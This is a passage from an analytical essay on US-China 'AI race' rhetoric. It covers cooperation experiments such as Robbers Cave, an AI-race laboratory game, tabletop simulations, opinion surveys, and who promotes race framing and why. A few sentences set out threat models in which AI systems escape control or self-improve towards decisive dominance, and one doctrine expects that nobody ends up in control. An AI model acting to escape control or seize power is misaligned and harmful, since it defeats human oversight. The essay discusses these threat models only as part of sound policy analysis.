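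Players can also judge each other by past conduct. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared messages with information about the other player's move in the previous round, using a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game of chicken. Messages were more effective when the game gave players reason to be truthful, and information about past moves was more effective when it did not. If the United States and China cannot agree on which game they are playing, an observed testing period is a safer basis for trust than a promise.

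### Robbers Cave and the superordinate goal

Names and promises don't change the players' interests. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif tested what happens when two hostile groups acquire a superordinate goal, a goal that both want and neither can reach alone. In the summer of 1954, he and his colleagues took 22 boys of about eleven, all from similar white, Protestant, middle-class families, to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The researchers posed as camp staff.

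Two groups of boys, who called themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers, lived apart for about a week and formed their own habits and loyalties. The staff then organised a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests, with medals and pocket knives for the winning group only. The groups burned each other's flags, raided each other's cabins and said they wanted nothing to do with each other.

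The researchers first tried contact alone, bringing the groups together for meals and films, but the boys threw food at each other. Then the staff created problems that affected everyone. The water supply failed, and boys from both groups searched the pipeline and cleared a blocked outlet. The camp could not afford to hire a film, so the groups pooled their money. A truck that was supposed to fetch food would not start, and the boys worked together to pull it with the rope from their tug-of-war.

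The boys were soon trading insults again after the first of these tasks, but the hostility faded over several days. Just after the tournament, 6% of the friends the Rattlers named were Eagles, and 8% of the friends the Eagles named were Rattlers. After the shared tasks, the figures were 36% and 23%. On the way home, the Rattlers spent a $5 prize on drinks for both groups.

Sherif's study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It had no control group of boys who kept camping after a tournament without being given shared goals, so part of the change could have come from the end of the contest. The boys still threw food at shared meals after the tournament, which counts somewhat against this explanation. The staff also blamed vandals for the water failure, which gave the boys a common enemy as well as a common goal, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two. With only one pair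 of groups, it is closer to a detailed case history than to an experiment on 22 independent people.

Later critics objected to how the researchers ran the camp. The boys did not know they were research subjects. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the writer Gina Perry used Sherif's archive and interviews with former campers to argue that the staff had done much to provoke the conflict. She also described a failed attempt in New York State in 1953. The boys there had made friends before the researchers divided them into groups. Staff took clothes and damaged belongings so that each group would blame the other, but the boys worked out that the adults were responsible. Sherif abandoned the study.

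The 1953 failure weakens the claim that competition alone makes people enemies. It is also mildly hopeful for AI policy, because people who already knew each other were harder to turn into rivals. That supports keeping up scientific exchanges between China and the United States. Race rhetoric gives officials a reason to restrict those exchanges.

The success of Sherif's 1954 experiment applies to some common goals better than to others. The boys could all feel thirsty, and they could see each other pulling on the rope. Two countries working together to detect escaped AI systems would have a similar task. Slowing frontier AI development is different because each side contributes by holding back, and neither can see whether its rival has stopped work in a secret laboratory. Sherif's problems also lasted only hours or days, and the staff made sure that neither group could solve them alone. Governments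 would have to keep up an AI agreement for years with no higher authority over them, and each might wonder whether it would do better alone.

### An AI race in the laboratory

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, each participant played a company competing with another for "technological supremacy". The researchers recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific between June 2024 and July 2025 and analysed the choices of 338, 44% of them South African. In every round, a player chose between safe development, which advanced the company by one step, and unsafe development, which advanced it by one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last.

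The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. At a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

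The table shows how often players chose unsafe development after the first round and what each player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length. The earnings follow from the rules of the game.

| Highest possible risk | Unsafe choices | Expected earnings if both are always safe | Expected earnings if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
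| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

At the two higher levels, players chose unsafe development more than half the time, even though two consistently unsafe players could expect to earn far less than two safe ones. The rules made cheating very tempting because, in a nine-round race, a player could beat an always-safe rival with a single unsafe move and face at most a 10% risk of losing the money.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the results supported neither. Players behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people who took bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose unsafe development. The researchers added the version with a 10% maximum risk later. They looked for patterns in how players responded to each other only after both predictions had failed.

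The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose unsafe development. In the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had been unsafe. A player who otherwise had an even chance of choosing unsafe development would then do so about 70% of the time. In the analysis registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the effect was much smaller and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction to rivals may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

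The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had been safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates were reversed, and players further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect.

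Every participant read the same instructions about a race for supremacy, so the experiment cannot show whether that language made them less careful. Players who lost the race were also safe from the winner's mistakes, whereas a country that loses an AI race could still be harmed if the winner lost control of its AI. People might be more careful if they shared their rival's risk, or they might reason that the danger was coming anyway and they might as well win.

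### Simulated governments

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that comes closer to real diplomacy. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu while AI becomes steadily more powerful. An independent interviewer questioned the three lead facilitators about 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which totalled almost 200 hours.

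The facilitators reported that companies generally emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and that teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc. They also reported that races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI, although both sides frequently reached that level of AI at about the same time. Theft of models or algorithms was among the most common events in all the games.

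Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. This was hard and usually needed governments to step in, for instance by nationalising their companies or forming partnerships with them. Even after teams had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, deception was common. Elections made American policy less consistent, and they could also weaken any common goal that has to last beyond one presidency.

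Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that an agreement to respect the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states was critical to success. With such an agreement in place, they became more willing to accept a Chinese lead. This suggests respect for autonomy as a common goal, though governments rarely mention it. Such a guarantee would make losing the race less terrible, so it could reduce the pressure to race even without much more trust between states.

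These are expert impressions without effect sizes. Nobody randomly assigned teams to hear hostile or friendly speeches. The designers built the game around a race and intended it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it is unsurprising that players raced and that the races went badly. The results are more useful as a list of ways an agreement could fail. A negotiator who has watched a team sign a safety pact and then cheat will probably ask harder questions about inspections.

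### What voters make of an arms race

A government might use race rhetoric because voters respond to it, so its effect on the public also matters. Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults and included an experiment on an arms race with China. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, every respondent first read that leading analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning", with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in surveillance, autonomous weapons and other systems.

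About a quarter of the respondents then went straight to the questions. The rest read one of three short news articles:

- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The article on the risks of an arms race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
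- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people rather than to destroy civilisation.

Respondents rated how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, respondents agreed weakly with both.

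Zhang and Dafoe report that the Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, which does not mean that 27 in every 100 people changed sides. The other two articles had little effect, and none of the three did much to increase support for cooperation. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* shows that between 12% and 15% of each group answered "don't know" or skipped the question, so a rise in these answers does not explain the results.

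The result for Musk is hard to interpret because Hawking's article carried the same warning about war and added a common purpose, yet changed little. Perhaps Musk was more persuasive, or perhaps an appeal to all humanity distracted readers from the specific danger. The result could also be due to chance. The experiment compared three articles on two statements, and six independent comparisons at the usual 5% standard would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. This one finding is too weak a basis for designing an international campaign.

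The nationalist article's failure does not show that race rhetoric is harmless either. Even the people who read no article had just learned that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured only what a nationalist argument added once people had the race in mind. To measure the effect of race framing itself, Zhang and Dafoe would have needed another group that read about American and Chinese AI without mention of a race.

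Two small online experiments, with 39 and 40 American participants, tried more elaborate methods. The first led people through questions about whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI. The second asked them to imagine being the US president and deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough there. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to international cooperation.

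An experiment this small, with 20 people in each of two groups, will usually detect an effect only if it is very large, about 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting an effect a third as large would take about 175 people in each group. Participants also tended to favour cooperation strongly from the start, which left little room for an increase. The results of the two experiments are therefore compatible with either no effect or a moderate effect that would matter in an election.

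### Labels, relative position and a rival's conduct

Of all these results, changing the game's name in the Wall Street Game experiment had the largest effect on behavior that involved no promise, and the effect appeared in two very different groups. The evidence that relative position affects safety is weaker, because it comes from an exploratory analysis whose result changes with the method. But the two experiments used different games, and neither varied both labels and position, so comparing the sizes of their effects would mean little.

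Labels also seem to matter most at the start. Players of the Wall Street Game and the Community Game had only the name to guide their first move, but afterwards they could respond to what their partners did. Cooperation then declined under both names. In the AI race game, too, the rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than anything else in the main analysis. Race rhetoric could therefore do the most harm before either country has shown how it will behave. If it leads two governments to start racing, each will weigh any softer language later against what the other has already done.

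A better experiment could use the rules of the AI race but call it a race for supremacy for half the pairs and a joint safety project for the other half. In each half, some players would start a step behind. Another group could receive a boast or a promise from the rival before the first round. This would show whether the label still matters when someone is losing, and whether a hostile statement makes the other player less careful. None of the experiments so far has tested the second question, although the case against race rhetoric depends on the answer.

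### From volunteers to officials

The usual objection to such research is that ministers and generals have more experience and information than students, and face higher stakes. The Israeli pilots partly answer this objection, since they had chosen a military career and responded to the game's name much as the Stanford students did. Joshua Kertzer of Harvard found broader support in 2022, when he compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups responded more similarly than political scientists tend to assume, so it would be a mistake to dismiss an effect merely because the participants were volunteers.

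But governments, unlike volunteers, decide in groups, and psychologists have repeatedly found that groups play the prisoner's dilemma more competitively than individuals do. Governments also have intelligence services, which will question a friendly message in ways a student's partner could not. Both differences suggest that cooperative labels and promises would affect governments less than the laboratory results imply. Repeated dealings have the opposite effect, because a government that breaks a promise will meet the same rival again, while the students in Barcelona changed partners at random.

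The largest difference between these experiments and politics is probably the domestic audience. No participant in these games could win votes or a bigger budget by boasting, and none had to explain a concession to a legislature. An official might respond to a Community Game label as the pilots did and still promise at a rally to win the AI race. To study this, researchers would need to give some players an audience that rewards tough talk and see whether their rivals learn to ignore it.

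## Who speaks of an AI race and who believes in it

Unlike the volunteers in those experiments, politicians and executives who talk about an AI race usually have people at home to impress. A senator wants votes, a defence contractor wants orders, and an editor at a Chinese state magazine wants to persuade foreign readers. Their statements are public, so researchers can trace who uses race rhetoric and what they ask for when they do. It is harder to find out who believes it, because sincere and insincere speakers can use the same words.

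### Studies of race rhetoric

In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles from a seven-year period. The number that described AI development as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. A follow-up, *Contending Frames*, compared the competition story with three others: killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Both studies came out before ChatGPT and describe a different era, but anyone who collects quotations about an AI race will still find more every year simply because people write more about AI.

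*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) uses thematic analysis to sort the ideas that recur in the US "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. One is "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. China also appeared as a bad example. One speaker urged the committee not to adopt "the Chinese model approach", meaning state-driven regulation. So people can cite China to argue against regulation without claiming that China is ahead or that there is a race.

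In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney draws on Asian American and Asian diaspora studies to interpret American talk of an arms race. She argues that it depends on the myth of a "clash of civilisations", which presents China and the United States as separate and opposed cultures and so makes cooperation hard to imagine. She also argues that it revives older images of Asia, including the "Yellow Peril", which is the European and American fear of being overrun or controlled by China, and techno-Orientalism, which pictures Asian societies as technologically advanced but less than fully human. Her reading explains why a story about chips and software can arouse such strong feelings. An interpretive study cannot establish how common the imagery is or whether it changes readers' minds.

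In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, Yujia He and Richard Heeks reviewed academic and policy writing on the related idea of an AI cold war between the two countries. They found that securitisation, which means treating a subject as a matter of national security, largely drives this narrative. Officials and commentators treat AI this way because the same innovations have civilian and military uses.

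Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the most direct claim about where race rhetoric comes from. In May 2025, seven years after his paper with Stephen Cave, he published the working paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence to dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. In April 2026, he and three co-authors published *When the Chips Are Down*, which presents technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race.

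One of those co-authors described the research in Transformer. The team traced how the American technology industry had used the China story since 2017 in newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. The article is good evidence of who made the argument and what policies they wanted, but it includes no counts, so it cannot establish what share of American speech about AI takes this form. The comparison with China is also uneven, because the American evidence includes a great deal of lobbying, while most of the Chinese evidence comes from government plans and the opinions of specialists. A fairer test would compare the same kinds of sources from both countries, such as government plans or company statements.

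### How American the story is

The White House's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and it compares the contest to the space race. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes this as a contest with one finish line and one victor. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo writes that the winner-takes-all view has taken hold in Washington, including at most of its think tanks.

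American officials have disagreed about what winning the AI race would mean. Under President Joe Biden, senior officials worried that China would reach AGI first and gain an irreversible advantage, so they restricted its access to advanced chips. Several of President Trump's advisers reject the premise. According to Transformer, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. Krishnan and Sacks served an administration committed to winning an AI race, but they did not believe in the race to AGI that had worried Biden's officials.

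The Chinese government also uses competitive language. In its 2017 plan, published eight years before *Winning the Race*, it set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. This is race framing because it gives a national programme a rank to reach and a deadline.

But wanting to lead an industry by 2030 is different from wanting to reach superintelligence first and rule the world with it. Beijing's most comprehensive recent blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent purposes are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only as something whose "development paths" China will explore. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more naturally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds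 more like a versatile tool than a rival to the human mind.

In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke report that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and regard current methods as promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a state crash programme. They point to a 2024 reform resolution that led to an April 2025 law promising private firms stronger protection. A government about to take over its laboratories for a secret AGI programme would be unlikely to make such protection a priority.

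Published plans could hide a secret programme, but the location of the chips is harder to fake, so it is better evidence. Transformer points out that any serious state-led attempt to build AGI would have to concentrate computing power, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. This evidence covers only the present, not what Chinese leaders might order next year.

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba and Meta among the established firms that openly aim for superintelligence. Chinese companies still spend much less than American ones. Zhipu had raised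 about $2 billion from funding rounds and its share sale, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. A company's ambitions also do not show what its government intends, in China or in the United States.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion holds up if it is read as narrowly as he stated it. Americans did most to create and spread the story that China is sprinting for superintelligence and that the winner will dominate everyone else. They did not invent the idea that countries compete to lead in AI, which Chinese planners and Vladimir Putin were both promoting in 2017. Xiao, writing in Beijing, calls the race a defining feature of how the two countries talk to each other, and thinks it affects officials, companies and the public in both. An international body that campaigned against talk of superintelligence and dominance would therefore be asking far more of Washington than of Beijing.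 If it campaigned against all talk of national leadership, China would also have to rewrite its own plans.

### What the speakers gain

The China argument is useful to Americans who want very different things. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, describing it as an open secret in Washington. The article's examples include these:

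| Speaker | Year | Warning | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI | 2017 | China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | 2018 | American firms would fall behind Chinese ones | Fewer limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
| The National Security Commission on AI, under Eric Schmidt | 2021 | China's plans, resources and progress should worry all Americans | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
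| A campaign website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | 2024 | A Californian bill would let China take the lead | Defeat of the bill, which required safety tests on powerful models |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Authoritarian AI built by the Chinese Communist Party might prevail | More data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

The first row comes from a New Yorker report. An American official later concluded that Altman's claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch". This is rare evidence about whether a speaker believes what he says, because the official heard the claim in private and could look into it. But it concerns one claim by one man, and other speakers may be sincere.

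Some have invested their money in line with what they say. Soon after Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essays on superintelligence, he started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly now manages more than $1.5 billion. Game theorists would call this a costly signal, and it suggests that he really expects demand for computing power to grow. It does not show whether he thinks China is racing, since the fund would profit from an American boom either way.

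The race argument can also support opposite policies. Anthropic's head, Amodei, wants tighter chip controls on China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both say they want the United States to win. Because this shared goal does little to determine which policy each company supports, it is reasonable to look at what each one sells.

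Chinese criticism of the race metaphor also serves a country's interests. Beijing Review, a state magazine, published *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) just after the September summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. In it, the Brazilian sociologist Edemilson Paraná argues that race language "is not politically neutral". He says it has become entangled in the United States with arguments for data centres, flexible regulation and the position of leading American firms. He thinks AI has become too important for strategic competition to soften, and that the task is to govern it. He objects that the race story worsens the security dilemma, since American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese progress then seems to Washington to justify more restrictions.

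Xiao shares the common worries about haste and mistrust, and adds that supply chains, researchers and open-source software still cross borders, so when one country gains, the other often doesn't lose.

These arguments are sound, and many American critics make them too, but they also suit Beijing. American chip controls depend on the belief that China must not catch up, so a Chinese government that wants the chips has good reason to discredit that belief. Language about openness also helps Chinese companies whose free models have become popular abroad. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke acknowledge in The Wire China that China gains soft power and goodwill from such models, and expect the government to keep supporting them for that reason. A country that is behind loses little by calling for an end to the race, so its sincerity would be easier to judge if it took the lead and still called for one.

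Western critics also have interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about AGI and China. The funder's interests do not explain the article's conclusion, since the article criticizes the policy those groups helped design.

### Race framing as an argument against regulation

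In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, studies one use of the race story, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." This is the belief that a country should give up safety oversight because every month gained is worth more to its security than any reduction in risk. Abiri grants that national security matters and asks whether deregulation provides it. He does not address whether "arms race" is an apt metaphor.

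The belief is correct only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers substantially, and the lead makes the country safer overall. Abiri disputes all three. The measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so he thinks a country would permanently lose safeguards for only a temporary advantage. He argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and compares them to the environmental standards that in his account helped create Tesla and BYD. Finally, he argues that powerful systems without safeguards could help hostile states with propaganda and small groups with biological weapons, and could eventually escape control.

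The second of these arguments relies heavily on research into environmental law, as Abiri acknowledges. It may not apply to AI. A carmaker that meets an emissions standard six months late loses some sales, but a government that expects a decisive military advantage from AI will not accept that its situation is comparable.

Politicians and AI companies often describe AI development as a race between countries. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States said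 the country would lose to China without it. According to the AI Now Institute, the race frame grew from a sporadic talking point into an institutional position shared by government, the military and industry.

None of this shows that race framing caused deregulation. To show that, a researcher would need evidence that officials would have kept a rule if nobody had mentioned China. The history of specific decisions points in different directions:

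- President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, which was also the day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right. But the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The race argument in this case defended a decision that the party had already made.
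- The ban on state laws passed the House of Representatives in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Warnings about China were not enough to save it.
- Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the Californian bill in 2024, which looks like a success for the campaign against it. The main reason he gave was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost and not by how risky their use was.
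- Belief in a race does seem to have produced the Biden administration's chip controls. Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Those officials were explaining their own motives in private, which is better evidence than a speech. The result, however, was more government intervention, not less.

Race framing seems to work mainly as a justification that people can share even when they support a policy for other reasons. It can bring together legislators who would not vote to lower technology companies' costs but would vote to beat China. But if an international body persuaded leaders to stop using it, the companies would probably keep asking for the same policies using other arguments, such as jobs or the difficulty of following fifty sets of state rules.

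The effect on Chinese debate may be larger, though the evidence is a single conversation. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published *Winning the Race*. A Chinese participant in one meeting said that the document's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This fits the theory of the security dilemma, which predicts that one country's boasts will weaken those who argue for caution in another. The anonymous remark is evidence that somebody in China experienced it that way, but not that any policy changed.

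### Whether there is a race

People who deny that there is an AI race may mean that China is not racing, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China, or that there is nothing to win, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the real race to AGI is between American companies.

Law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that a military AI race, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line, because armies can keep adding AI capabilities forever. The leader could end the contest only by permanently disabling its rival, through conquest, destruction or a credible threat of annihilation. If American officials have that in mind when they talk about winning, Arbel and Tokson write, they should say so openly.

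They next argue that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that spent longer reasoning before it answered. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched it with R1 four months later. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training on its models' answers, which it says they collected in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

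Arbel and Tokson also doubt that the economic benefits of winning would last. Customers can switch to a cheaper AI model when one appears, and few AI products become more valuable to each user because others use them. They compare an American lead in AI to a lead in medicines or cars, which would be worth having but would not justify abandoning the usual weighing of costs and benefits.

They acknowledge exceptions, such as the decades-long leads that countries have held in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and skills that nobody can download. This concession weakens their case more than they allow, because developers train the best AI models on chips made with those machines. An idea such as o1's can reach China in four months, but the hardware needed to exploit it fully does not. ChinaTalk's estimate that China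 lags by several months is consistent with ideas spreading faster than chips.

The best case for a race that somebody can win is what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine". They describe it without endorsing it, drawing on writers such as Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Dan Hendrycks. It has three steps:

1. AI systems learn to do most of the work of AI research. Progress no longer depends on human experts and accelerates sharply, so even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up.
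2. The leader uses its AI to invent new weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, coordinated swarms of drones, or missile defences strong enough to defeat a nuclear strike.
3. The leader can then stop every other AI programme, by threats or by force, at little cost to itself.

On this view, the race does have a finish line, which is the moment when AI starts to improve itself. A lead of a few months could then be decisive. Leaks would matter less, because the leader would have built better systems by the time anyone copied the old ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself wrote that such a point is plausible, so he did not mean by "fiction" that a decisive lead is impossible.

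How much a head start matters depends on how quickly self-improving AI would progress. If two countries' systems began to improve themselves six months apart, and each then doubled in capability every three months, the leader's AI would stay four times as capable as its rival's, and the rival would reach each level six months later. For the lead to grow as the doctrine requires, each doubling would have to take less time than the one before. If each took longer, the ratio would shrink towards one.

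Arbel and Tokson expect the slower course because returns to research usually diminish and self-improving AI would still need hardware, factories and electricity. Rendall and colleagues think an early form of self-improvement may already be visible, given how much AI engineers now rely on coding agents, but they also cite sceptics who expect procurement and production to slow progress. Nobody has yet observed whether the doublings get faster. The second step is equally uncertain because it has to work against nuclear forces that Arbel and Tokson say China often keeps off computer networks.

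The doctrine also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues call this its main difference from the "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect equally fast progress but think nobody will end up in control. Evidence that progress is accelerating therefore does not by itself favour racing, because it makes both doctrines more plausible and they lead to opposite advice.

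A race can be real, and do just as much damage, even if nobody can win it. The historian Niall Ferguson wrote for the Hoover Institution (2026) that there are "two barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He may well be right about the companies, which compete openly to release the best model. Whether he is right about the superpowers depends on how they act, and the United States has done some racing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into a range of military systems and explicitly accepted less safety for more speed, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

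The evidence so far supports a race among American companies and some racing by the American military. There is much less evidence of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence. That could change if talk of a race proves self-fulfilling, as Arbel and Tokson also warn.

### What the public believes

Leaders who use race rhetoric often assume that voters agree with it. In the spring of 2025, researchers at RAND asked a representative panel of 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI. On a scale from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"), 37% chose 10 and 72% chose at least 6. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38% chose the maximum and 72% chose at least 6. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public gives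 a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win.

A later survey appears to show less support. In June 2026 Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Only 43% called it extremely or very important, while 34% said "somewhat" and 22% said "not too" or "not at all". Support may have fallen in the intervening year, but the difference could equally come from the answer options. A respondent with a mild preference could pick 6 or 7 on RAND's scale and count towards the 72%, but would probably have chosen "somewhat" in Pew's survey. If "somewhat" counts as support, Pew's total is 77%, slightly above RAND's.

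Among Republicans and Republican leaners, 54% considered American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. The gap between generations was wider, with 56% of people aged 65 and over holding this view, compared with 26% of those under 30. A politician who promises to win the AI race is therefore speaking mostly to older and Republican voters.

Pew also asked whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI. 12% said the United States, 36% said China, 18% said they were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Most specialists put American companies ahead, so the most common answer, like the old belief in a missile gap, does not fit the evidence well. The survey does not show why people think China is ahead. Years of warnings about falling behind may have contributed, as may the publicity around DeepSeek or a general sense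 that China manufactures everything.

Fear of China also seems unrelated to enthusiasm for AI. In RAND's survey, people who knew more about AI considered it more important for America to lead, but were no more or less worried about China leading. The researchers infer that the worry reflects feelings about China in general. If so, replacing the word "race" in speeches about AI would do little to reduce that worry.

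Neither survey asked whether people would give up safety to stay ahead, which is the question that matters most for racing. People can want their country to lead and still want its laboratories to finish their safety tests. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to an answer. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, with at least 2,000 in each. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and operated at either the national or the international level. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could measure how much each one affected the choice.

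Across all seven countries, putting safety before innovation made the largest difference. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that did so, which means that they picked it about 56% of the time and the alternative about 44%. The preferences for government over company authority and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. The countries differed as follows:

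| Country | Safety or innovation? | Governments or companies? | International or national rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference, leaning to safety | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
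| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

The last column is discouraging for a common goal because, of the seven publics, only those of the two leading AI powers did not favour international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences also follow their country's competitive position. That explanation fits, but China and the United States also differ from the other five countries in many other ways, such as size and military power, and two cases are too few to separate these causes.

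The American respondents were undecided rather than hostile, so a president who signed an agreement with China would not be defying them. "International" could mean a treaty with a rival, a club of allies or a UN agency, and people might feel differently about each. Across the seven countries, respondents favoured international rules most strongly for military AI, where a race between the powers would be most dangerous. On average, respondents rated even the less popular kinds of regulation above the middle of the scale.

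The first column is more relevant to racing. Americans were among the respondents who most strongly preferred safety to innovation. Taken with the surveys by Pew Research Center and RAND, this suggests that many Americans want their country to lead but have not agreed to weaken safeguards to achieve that. However, the proposals did not mention China, and voters might answer differently if a candidate told them that safety rules would let China win. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did. Ministers and the executives who lobby them mostly come from that group.

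## Earlier attempts to restrain hostile speech and share technical goals

Governments have tried to restrain one another's hostile language for almost a century. In September 1931 Poland, which had good reason to fear its neighbours, asked the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, to work on "moral disarmament". Polish diplomats argued that smaller armies would achieve little while schoolbooks, newspapers and films taught people to hate neighbouring countries. They wanted states to revise their textbooks and let courts punish incitement to war.

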